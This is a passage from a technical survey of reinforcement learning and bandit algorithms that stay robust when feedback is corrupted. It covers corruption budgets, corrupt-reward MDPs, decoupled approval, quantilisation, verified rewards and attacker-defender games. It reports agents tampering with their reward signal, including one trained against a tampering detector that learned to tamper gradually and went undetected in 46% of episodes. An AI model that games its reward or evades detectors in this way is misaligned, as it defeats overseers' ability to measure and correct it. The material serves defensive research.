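The simplest repair is to widen the intervals. Suppose a learner has tried one action 100 times and knows that the attacker's total is at most 10. The false reports can have moved the average by at most 10/100 = 0.1, so adding 0.1 on each side makes the interval valid again. Bogunovic and colleagues proved the equivalent for Gaussian processes. False readings with a total of $C$ move the estimate at $x$ by at most $C\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the noise level that the method assumes. The learner therefore replaces $\beta$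 with

$$\beta + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

With these intervals, the learner no longer rules out the high peak, and it finds the peak once the attacker runs out of budget. But it explores this cautiously even when no one is attacking, and its regret is roughly $C\sqrt{T}$ instead of $C + \sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds and $C = 1{,}000$, the bound is a million, or one per round, so it is vacuous.

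To avoid this drawback when there is no attack, Bogunovic and colleagues run two learners side by side, an idea they took from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*.

1. In each round, the algorithm picks the "slow" learner with probability $1/C$ and the "fast" learner otherwise. Only the learner it picks acts and sees the reading.
2. The attacker may know these probabilities, but it has to fix its changes before the draw. On average, the slow learner therefore receives a share of $1/C$ of the total $C$, which is 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it receives no more than $3 + B_0\ln(1/\delta)$, where $B_0$ limits the size of the function and of each change. For $B_0 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 7.6, whether $C$ is a hundred or a million.
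3. The slow learner widens its intervals by a small constant to cover this amount. The fast learner uses ordinary intervals, but it never tests a setting that the slow learner has ruled out.
4. If the fast learner's upper limit for some setting falls below the slow learner's lower limit, the readings are almost certainly corrupted. The algorithm then switches permanently to the method with wide intervals.

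With uncorrupted readings, the two learners together do nearly as well as GP-UCB. Under attack, the fast learner acts about $C$ times for every time the slow one does, so it can repeat a bad choice about $C$ times before the slow learner rules it out. This again multiplies the regret by $C$.

If the designer does not know $C$, the same idea works with more learners. Learner $\ell$ acts with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and a million rounds require 20 learners. Any learner with $2^{\ell} \ge C$ is robust because it acts rarely enough to encounter little corruption. When it rules out a setting, all the learners that act more often stop using that setting too, so the designer does not need to know which learners are robust. If $C$ is 1,000, learner 10 is robust, and it acts in about one round in 1,024.

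It is unclear how much a better method could reduce the factor of $C$. A Gaussian process learns about each setting from its neighbours, so one false reading can damage the estimates for many settings. Cai and Scarlett (2021) proved in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that, for fairly rough functions, any learner that does not randomise must lose at least order $C^{\nu/(d+\nu)}\,T^{d/(d+\nu)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\nu$ measures smoothness. With $d = \nu = 2$, this is $\sqrt{CT}$, or about 32,000 in a million rounds with $C = 1{,}000$. Learners that randomise might do better.

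### Choosing between guesses of C

Reaching $\sqrt{T} + C$ in MDPs took several steps. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) introduced the problem of learning in an MDP that an adversary can corrupt in some episodes. Its bound contains both $C\sqrt{T}$ and $C^2$. Chen and colleagues removed the $C\sqrt{T}$ term by treating each policy as an action in a bandit. Their learner keeps trying every policy, but tries those that look worse less often, so a good policy can recover from falsified early results. Their bound still has a $C^2$ term, and the method needs too much computation to be practical.

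Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to prove regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ for a learner that does not know $C$. Their result is for tabular MDPs, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table, and it allows corruption of both rewards and transitions. The table compares their bound, in the last row, with five earlier ones that they list. It assumes a million episodes with a reward of at most 1 each, and ignores constants. "Empty" means that the bound exceeds the total possible reward. The comparison is rough because some papers count corrupted episodes and others add up the size of the changes.

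| Bound | $C$ = 100 | $C$ = 1,000 | $C$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 111,000 | empty | empty |
| $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 11,000 | empty | empty |
| $(1+C)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$ | 100,000 | 178,000 | 562,000 |
| $\sqrt{T} + C^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | 47,000 | 101,000 | 465,000 |
| $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$ | 10,000 | 32,000 | 316,000 |
| $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

Wei and colleagues start from learners that work well when given an upper limit on $C$. A learner with a lower limit is faster but less robust, so it may be wrong. Their algorithm runs several learners with different limits and compares the results.

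1. The lowest guess is about $\sqrt{T}$, say 1,024, because a smaller $C$ would not improve the bound anyway. Further learners guess 2,048, 4,096 and so on, up to about a million.
2. In each episode, the algorithm picks one learner at random. The learner with the lowest guess acts about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, the next an eighth. Each learner therefore expects to see only its share of the corruption it guards against. For every one of them this comes to about 512, so they can all learn at roughly the same speed.
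3. The algorithm rescales each learner's total reward by how often it acted and compares the totals. The rewards may themselves be false, so the test includes a margin for corruption as well as for chance.
4. If a learner does worse than one with a higher guess by more than the margin, the true $C$ is almost certainly above the lowest guess. The algorithm then drops the lowest guess and starts again with the rest.

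Each restart doubles the lowest guess, so restarts are few and not knowing $C$ adds only logarithmic factors to the regret. The attacker may adapt to everything that happened in earlier episodes but must commit to its changes before the learner acts. The regret is based on how each policy would have done in the uncorrupted MDP, regardless of where corrupted transitions took the agent.

If the best policy beats the second best by a margin $\Delta$, Wei and colleagues can replace $\sqrt{T}$ with the smaller of $\sqrt{T}$ and $1/\Delta$. The term $C$ stays as it is, so this helps mainly when there is little corruption.

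The matching lower bound comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, even a learner that knows $C$ can lose at least order

$$\sqrt{SAK} + C\,SA.$$

The bound of Wei and colleagues matches this in its dependence on $C$ and the number of episodes. The factor $SA$ makes a large difference in practice. With $S = 20$ states, $A = 5$ actions, a million episodes and $C = 1{,}000$, the expression comes to 110,000 with the factor and 2,000 without it.

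A simple case suggests where the factor comes from. Suppose only one of 100 actions gives a reward, and an attacker who sees each choice cancels that reward of 1 whenever the learner tries the action. The learner has to try it $C$ times before the attacker runs out of budget. Since the learner does not know which action that is, it has to try all the others about as often, which takes about $100C$ attempts.

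### Giving less weight to unfamiliar data

A learner cannot use a table if the rover's state is a camera image. It has to generalise from states it has visited to similar ones, so a false reading in one state also distorts its estimates for similar states. Wei and colleagues show that in linear models, standard algorithms with a straightforward adjustment for corruption can lose order $\sqrt{CT}$, even if the attacker corrupts only $C$ rounds. They reach $\sqrt{T} + C$ in linear models too, but only with methods that take too much computation.

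Much of the later progress comes from giving less weight to readings from places the learner has rarely visited. One false reading hardly matters among a hundred others from the same place, but it can determine the learner's estimate for a place it has visited only once.

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, use this idea for a learner that builds an explicit model of how its actions change the state and plans with it. The learner chooses from a set of candidate models according to how probable they make the transitions it has recorded. For each record, it computes an uncertainty $U$, which is high if models that agree on the earlier data still disagree about this state and action. It then divides the record's contribution by

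$$\sigma = \max\{1,\ U/\alpha\}.$$

A false transition of size $c$ pulls the fit by an amount proportional to $cU/\sigma$. If $U = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, then $\sigma = 50$ and the pull is $0.01c$, compared with $0.5c$ without the weight. The pull of any record is at most $\alpha c$, so all the false records together pull by at most $\alpha C$. If $\alpha$ is about $1/C$, this bound stays roughly constant however large $C$ is. But the learner also discounts honest readings from unfamiliar places, so it needs more of them to learn the same thing.

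The resulting regret is of order

$$H \log B\,\sqrt{T\,E \log |\mathcal{M}|} \;+\; C\,H\,E,$$

ignoring logarithms of $T$. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models, and $B$ limits how far their probabilities can be from the true ones. $E$ is the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each one is still a surprise after all those before it. For linear MDPs with $d$ features, $E$ is of order $d$.

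Ye and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards and that the attacker alters only the transitions. They measure corruption by the largest relative change in any transition probability. Raising the chance of a slip from 1% to 10% counts as 9, while lowering it from 1% to nearly zero counts as just under 1. Hiding a rare danger therefore counts as much less corruption than creating one.

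They also proved a lower bound. For linear MDPs with at least three steps and enough episodes, there is always an environment in which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{(H-2)(d-1)\,C}{64},$$

even if the learner knows $C$. With $H = 10$ and $d = 33$, each unit of corruption costs at least 4 units of regret.

To set $\alpha$, the designer has to know or guess $C$. Ye and colleagues let the designer choose a tolerance $\bar C$. If the true $C$ is no higher than $\bar C$, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{T} + \bar C$; otherwise the guarantee no longer holds. With a tolerance of about $\sqrt{T}$, the bound is little higher than for ordinary learning. Over a million episodes, this covers corruption of up to about 1,000. A tolerance of 100,000 covers more corruption, but the regret bound is then of order 100,000 even if nobody attacks.

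### The best results in 2026

For tabular MDPs, $\sqrt{T} + C$ is still the benchmark. Schlisselberg and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues with the result and Wu and colleagues with the lower bound. Recent work mostly extends the guarantee to other kinds of learner or reduces the computation it requires.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) covers corruption combined with noise that often takes extreme values, as financial data do. Its method gives unfamiliar data less weight and also caps the influence of very large errors. An earlier method for both problems had to reprocess all past data in every round, whereas this one does the same small amount of computation each round. Its regret is still sublinear when the designer does not know $C$. But the noise increases the regret that corruption causes. If only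 the noise's moments up to order 1.5 are finite, each unit of corruption adds about $T^{1/6}$ times as much regret, or ten times as much over a million rounds.

*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) adds limited resources that the learner uses up as it acts. A master algorithm chooses between candidate learners, and not knowing $C$ adds a start-up term and a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret bound. Di and Gu reached the best possible rate for linear bandits with adversarial rewards and a known $C$, though nobody has an efficient algorithm for general action sets. Other researchers have extended the weighting idea to learners that see only which of two actions is better.

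Some bounds look much better than $\sqrt{T} + C$ because they measure a different kind of regret. Ito proved regret of order $\frac{\log N}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{\Delta}}$ for a learner that sees the losses of all $N$ actions, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best action and the next. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) has a bound of the same form, $U + \sqrt{UC}$, for MDPs. If $U$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 100,000, this comes to only 11,000. Ito's bound measures regret on the losses after corruption. If only the reports were false, up to $2C$ must be added to bound regret on the true losses, which removes the advantage.

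All these guarantees limit lost reward, and Stradi and colleagues note that such results do not address safety constraints.

### When the corruption never stops

A limit on total falsification is an assumption that an attacker has no reason to respect. An attacker who controls a sensor can falsify it every day. If the attacker changes one reading in ten by the full amount, $C$ is $T/10$, and the learner may lose a tenth of its reward forever. With the factor $SA$, the bound becomes vacuous at a much lower rate of corruption. The attacker also needs to reach only a small part of the system. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. If an adversary fully controls a single state or time step in every episode, the best bounds of this kind grow linearly with the number of episodes.

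Defenders of the approach can answer that the designer does not have to assume any particular limit, because the theorem of Wei and colleagues holds for every $C$, with a guaranteed loss that grows with the amount of falsification. They can also point to the lower bounds, which show that if the attacker can falsify a fixed share of all the feedback, no learner can guarantee a vanishing average loss from that feedback.

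Both answers are correct, but after a million episodes the operator cannot tell from the log whether $C$ was 1,000 or 100,000, and so whether the guaranteed loss was 2,000 or 101,000. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues gives some evidence, since it drops a guess at $C$ only if the corruption was almost certainly larger. If it drops nothing, the corruption may still have been large, because a consistent set of false reports can look just like an honest environment.

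The lower bounds also assume that the attacker can choose which feedback to falsify. Schlisselberg and colleagues show, for transitions, that knowing which parts of a system are exposed can make a big difference. In their model, an adversary controls the transitions at $\Lambda$ consecutive steps of each episode and can change them without limit. The regret is of order $H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$, which is sublinear in the number of episodes $K$.

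With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the largest possible loss is 10 million. The bound is about 400,000 with one exposed step and about 2.5 million with two. With three, it exceeds 10 million and so guarantees nothing. If the designer does not know which steps are exposed, the regret over $K$ episodes grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. However, the learner in this model always sees its true state and true loss, so the result covers a hostile environment but not false feedback.

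## The view that some feedback must be out of the opponent's reach

When an attacker never stops, the designer can secure some of the feedback and use it to check the rest. The designer then has to limit which feedback the attacker can corrupt, but not by how much or for how long.

### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues introduced the standard model for this approach in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They were thinking more of bugs, broken sensors and agents that interfere with their own rewards than of outside attackers, but the model works the same way whatever the cause. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

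A corrupt-reward MDP is an ordinary MDP in which each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns the true reward into the observed one:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In an honest state, $C_s$ leaves the reward as it is. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1. The agent sees only $\hat R$, but its regret depends on $\dot R$. The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in, and a policy's worst-case regret is its highest regret in any of them. (A policy here can use everything the agent has seen so far, so it includes the way the agent learns.)

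### A world and its mirror image

If every corruption function is possible, no policy can do well. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and the proof is short.

1. Take any world and build its mirror image, in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead. Adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same: $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$.
2. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
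3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that earns $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world therefore earns $t-G$ in the mirror world.
4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the first world. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror world is then $t-m$.
5. The agent's regret is $M-G$ in the first world and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$ in the mirror world. The two add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of $M-m$ or more.

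The difference $M-m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. If we apply the argument to the world where this difference is largest, we find that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Suppose a rover spends 100 steps at two sites. Site A reads 1 and site B reads 0, and either both readings are correct or both are reversed. A rover that stays at A has a regret of 0 if the readings are correct and 100 if they are reversed. A rover that picks a site by coin toss at each step has an expected regret of 50 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less. Distrusting high readings doesn't help either, because if the household robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes could be the false one.

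### Knowing that rewards may be false

Perhaps an agent would do better if it knew that observed rewards could be false, and if only a few states could give false ones. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises its expected *true* reward. It uses the observed rewards only as evidence and doesn't try to maximise them.

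Everitt and colleagues gave this agent easy conditions. At most $q$ states are corrupt, and the agent can reach every state and stay there as long as it likes. Good states are also plentiful, in that for every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. Even so, with $q = 2$ and $n$ states that might be corrupt, the agent's long-run regret can be as high as $1 - 1/n$ per step, which is nearly the maximum.

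Suppose ten sites give readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Each site always gives the same reading, so once the agent has visited them all, it has nothing more to learn. It then goes to the site it considers best, say the one that reads 1.0. But the readings also fit a world in which that site is really worth 0.1 and the site that reads 0.1 is really worth 1.0. Only two sites are corrupt in this world, and the agent loses 0.9 at every step. A more suspicious agent might prefer the site that reads 0.9, but the readings also fit a world in which that site is worth 0.1. The argument fails only if the agent's initial beliefs are so even that it ends up with no single favourite.

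The Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds it considers likely. An opponent has no reason to pick one of those worlds, and if the opponent knows the agent's beliefs, it can work out in advance what the agent will favour.

### Seeing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so if a corrupt state gives too high a reward, the agent has no other observation to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback as a remedy. While in state $s$, the agent receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if $s'$ is not observable from $s$. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone there for the true reward of standing in the shower. Every report the agent receives in a corrupt state may be false, but that state cannot affect the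 reports the agent receives in other states.

The agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state $s'$, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe $s'$ from a state that it knows to be honest;
- the agent can observe $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

Let $q = 1$, and suppose the agent can observe a crater from states A, B and C. The crater's true reward is 0.2. A and B report 0.2, while C reports 1.0. At most one report is false, so the two that agree must be right. With only A and C, the agent could not tell which report was false. With $q = 2$, four reports might split two against two, so the agent needs five.

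Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary MDP, and its average regret tends to zero. Everitt and colleagues proved that the Bayesian agent achieves this too, so its earlier problem was a lack of data.

The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has received a report on every state from every state that can observe it. The expected time is at most $4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$ steps, where $D$ measures how long it takes to get between the most distant states. With 10 states, 4 actions and $D = 3$, the bound is about 49 million steps. A rover that has to explore safely cannot wander at random, because it would enter every crater. But if honest states can observe all the others, the rover can learn every reward without leaving the honest states.

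Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless all the feedback is honest. Everitt and colleagues consider the conditions realistic for an agent that regularly returns to the laboratory, where a person carefully evaluates situations from elsewhere. An agent that infers what people want by watching them is a borderline case. If its camera misreads a person's actions in one place, and the agent cannot learn about that place from anywhere else, it has no way to correct the error.

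The vote also works only if the observers fail independently. An opponent who controls the radio link that carries all the reports can corrupt every one of them, however many observers there are.

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) proved that an agent can identify corrupt states without outside observers if the rewards in those states are "spiky" enough, standing out sharply from the rewards in nearby states. Such spikes are plausible for a short circuit in a shower, but a deliberate opponent could hide them by slightly raising the neighbouring rewards too.

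### Choosing at random among good options

If an agent has no second source of feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one of them at random and stays there. An opponent can make a few bad states look excellent, but if many states are good, the agent will probably pick a good one.

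Under the easy conditions above, at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ states really are worth $\delta$ or more, and at most $q$ false ones can join them. The agent therefore picks an honest state with probability at least $1 - q/((1-\delta)|S|)$ and then earns at least $\delta$ per step. A higher threshold raises the reward from an honest state but leaves fewer of them on the list. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits the average regret per step to

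$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If two of 1,000 states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.955. About 45 states reach it, and the agent picks a corrupt one at most 4.5% of the time. Its average regret is at most 0.09 per step, while the Bayesian agent's can reach 0.999.

The agent must randomise over states, not over actions as ε-greedy does. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward slightly less than 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A random action almost always leads to the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser picks each of the two states half the time.

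Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the other tiles were worth 0.1 each. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
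| Q-learning with softmax (better-looking actions are more likely) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and its *observed* reward was about 0.92 in all three grids. The quantiliser did far better on average, but its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45. It picks a tile once and stays there, so an unlucky pick affects the rest of the run. For 25 states, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which was the worst of the three thresholds with one good tile and the best with four. None of the grids has as many good tiles as the theorem assumes.

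This is a weak guarantee for safe exploration, because one run in twenty may still end in catastrophic failure. The agent also has to visit every state before it picks one.

How much performance quantilisation gives up depends on the task. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could have many winning policies to pick from by giving up only about that much observed reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the threshold works like a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it up, while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit on optimisation because it gives up too much performance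 by holding back all of an agent's planning, not just the harmful part.

### Asking about actions the agent does not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) adapted decoupled feedback to neural networks. In each state, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the *other* would be, and learns only from the answer.

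Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An ordinary agent sees a score of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that takes each action half the time gets an average bonus of 5, whichever action it asks about. Its average score is therefore 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working still scores 1 higher, as it does in the supervisor's ratings.

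Uesato and colleagues proved that this holds in general if the tampering adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so it could change its score by moving them. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned a true return of 1.0, while the best decoupled agent tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent trained on feedback it could not alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8. An agent that used the same kind of algorithm as the best decoupled agent, but asked about the action it took, tampered in 18% of episodes and earned 13.4.

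They also trained a network to detect tampering and penalised the ordinary agent whenever the network flagged it. The detector caught every tampering episode of an agent that had not trained against it, but the penalised agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The "opponent" in these tests was the agent itself. An outside opponent who can read the question can easily break the assumption by adding 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. Tampering then scores 10 and working scores 1, as they do for the ordinary agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

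Part of the improvement came from the supervisor's ratings. These already account for later consequences, so the agent gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of short-sighted training prevented language-model agents from gaming their rewards over several steps.

### How many verified rewards are enough

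A bandit learner has no other states from which to check a reward, but it may be able to obtain a limited number of readings that the attacker cannot alter, for example through a secure channel or an audit. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that order $\log T$ verified rewards are enough to restore the usual order $\log T$ regret over $T$ rounds, even if the attacker sees every action and can falsify every unverified reward. No learner can achieve this if the number of verified rewards is of lower order than $\log T$.

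Their simplest method verifies every reward until the learner is almost certain which action is best, and then takes that action for the rest of the run without looking at its rewards. The number of verifications is of order

$$\sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between action $i$ and the best action $i^*$. Take the earlier attack on a learner with two actions, worth 0.7 and 0.3 on average, over 100,000 rounds. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 72 verified tries of each action are enough to identify the better one with a probability of error of at most 1 in 100,000. The attacker, who could previously steer nearly the whole run by changing rewards by a total of 50, can then do nothing. If the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.4, each action takes about 1,150 tries.

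The learner doesn't know the gap in advance, so it cannot know how many verifications it will need. If it can make at most $N$, an attacker with an unlimited budget can force a regret of order $T\sqrt{K/N}$ with $K$ actions, because some gaps are too small to detect with $N$ verifications. With ten actions, a million rounds and 1,000 verifications, this is about 100,000, ignoring constants. Limiting the attacker's budget helps. Against an attacker who moves first and has a total budget of $C$, another of Rangi and colleagues' algorithms has regret of about $\min\{C,\ T/\sqrt{N}\}$, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions.

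*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) extended verification to teams of agents. If the agents share their raw readings, one false reading enters the estimates of all $N$ agents and can do $N$ times as much damage. In Shi's method, each agent shares only a recommended action and a confidence interval computed from verified readings alone. The others ignore any recommendation whose interval is too wide or too low. Once the team has verified about $K\log(\cdot)/\Delta^2$ readings, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, its regret no longer depends on how much the attacker falsifies.

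The number of readings to verify can still be large. Shi's largest simulations have 20 agents, 20 actions, five objectives and 10,000 rounds. At that size, with a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the number comes to about 44,000, ignoring constant factors. This is more than a fifth of all the readings the team takes.

Verification in a bandit also comes after the action. If the rover has driven into a crater, a verified reading can only confirm the crash. The agent can avoid the crash only if it can check an action without taking it, as with decoupled feedback, or if its cost readings are uncorrupted from the start.

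Some agents cannot get true feedback about every action. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents whose rewards pass through a monitor that may hide them. In its example, going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the agent can never find out which.

The verified readings may contain errors, provided that the opponent does not choose them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) examines training in which automatic tests score groups of answers. If all the scores in a group are reversed at random with probability $p$, the average update is $1-2p$ times the correct one. At $p = 0.3$, learning is slower but still goes in the right direction on average. This result depends on the reversals being random, so it may not hold if an opponent picks which groups to reverse.

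### When most of the sources lie

People who rate an agent's behaviour are also observers, and a majority of them may be wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study raters who are honest on some topics and biased on others, so liars can be a majority on the topics that matter. They argue that no way of combining the ratings can then work, again because opposite situations can produce the same ratings. Suppose two of ten raters are honest and prefer A, two liars report the exact opposite, and the other six praise everything. The agent sees two raters for A and two for B. It would see the same ratings if B were better and the two raters who prefer B were the honest ones.

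Their remedy is to audit a random fraction $p$ of the rounds, which reveals whether the chosen action was really good. The agent uses the audits to learn, for each rater, on which topics to trust that rater, and weights all the other ratings accordingly. The regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon T,$$

where $d_{VC}$ measures how complicated the pattern of lying is, $d$ is the number of features that describe a topic, and $\epsilon$ is the largest bias that the agent tolerates in a rater it trusts. Auditing a quarter as often doubles the first term. In simulations with two honest raters, three who lied on half the topics and five who praised everything, auditing about 5% of rounds was enough, while below about 1% the agent did not learn whom to trust. Taking the median rating, a common defence against outliers, did worse than using the ratings as they came.

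*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) found a similar limit without audits, in simulated robots that learned from several experts' preferences. More feedback helped once reliable experts were a majority, but not when adversarial ones dominated. When feedback was scarce, replacing an expert who answered at random with one who always lied improved the result in three of four comparisons. The liar helped because an agent can reverse consistently false answers, but a deliberate opponent would avoid being that consistent.

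### If the opponent chooses after seeing the policy

Everitt and colleagues fix the corruption function before the agent starts, which seems to describe a faulty sensor better than an opponent, but their results also cover an opponent who reads the agent's whole learning rule and then decides which $q$ states to corrupt and how. They measure worst-case regret, which takes the worst world for each policy, and this opponent is choosing that world. The Bayesian agent still fails, the vote still works whichever $q$ observers give false reports, and the quantiliser's bound holds wherever the corrupt states are.

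The quantiliser needs its random choice to be unpredictable. If the opponent knows the random numbers in advance, it can work out which place on the list the agent will pick and put a worthless state there. Learning the numbers after the agent has explored doesn't help the opponent, because the agent has already made its choice and no longer reacts to the readings.

Much more changes if the opponent can move the corruption during the run, a case that Everitt and colleagues leave open. In the earlier example of the crater with a true reward of 0.2 and three observers, the opponent can corrupt whichever observer the agent is visiting and restore it afterwards. Only one state is corrupt at a time, but the agent collects three reports of 1.0. The vote is reliable only if $q$ counts every state that is corrupt at any point in the run. The quantiliser also loses its guarantee, because the opponent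 can falsify each state's reward when the agent explores it. An observer that the opponent can never reach still reports the true reward.

Verified rewards remain reliable for the same reason. Knowing which readings the agents are verifying does not help Shi's attacker, because it cannot alter those readings and the agents make their final choice from them alone. Ghasemi and Crowley use audits to decide how far to trust unaudited ratings. This gets more use out of each audit but requires the raters to lie in the same way throughout. Their guarantee does not cover a rater who earns trust by being honest for a thousand rounds and then starts lying, or an opponent who corrupts the audits.

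## The view that the learner should plan against the opponent as a player

The guarantees for limited corruption and for secured feedback hold whatever the opponent wants. But designers often know something about the opponent's aims and limits. For example, someone who tampers with a delivery robot to steal parcels can reach it only on certain streets and has to avoid notice. The third way to protect a learner is to model these aims and limits, then choose the policy that does best against the opponent's most effective response.

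This makes the problem a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender goes first, because an attacker can often study a system before attacking it. (Planners use the same kind of game to schedule patrols against poachers.)

### Attack as planning, defence as a game

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker up to four chances to interfere in each time step. It can

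1. move the environment into a different state,
2. falsify what the victim observes,
3. replace the action the victim has chosen,
4. falsify the reward.

A list of permitted manipulations limits what the attacker can do at each point. For example, the attacker may be able to replace a camera image only with a similar-looking one.

If the victim follows a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its states record what has happened so far in the current time step, its actions are the permitted manipulations, and the victim's reactions are part of the environment. The attacker's reward can be the victim's loss, or 1 whenever the victim takes a target action. The attacker can therefore compute the best attack with standard planning methods, usually in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the attacker doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy, it can learn the attack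 by trial and error.

The defender looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value $V_1$ against the attacker's best response:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\nu}.$$

$BR(\pi)$ is the set of attacks $\nu$ that serve the attacker best against $\pi$. If several are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the most harmful one. McMahan and colleagues argue against preparing for one known attack, because the attacker can invent another. It could also lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker.

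The defender can work out its best policy backwards from the last time step. Suppose a hostile attacker can only replace actions. In state $s$ at step $h$, the defender computes

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{a' \in B(s,a)} \Big[ r_h(s,a') + \mathbb{E}\,V_{h+1}(s') \Big],$$

where $B(s,a)$ lists the actions that the attacker can substitute for $a$, and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose a rover can drive along a ledge, which is worth 10, or take a detour, which is worth 6. On the ledge, the attacker can turn the rover towards the drop, which costs 100, and on the detour it can do nothing. The ledge is then worth −100 and the detour 6, so the defender takes the detour. The whole computation takes polynomial time.

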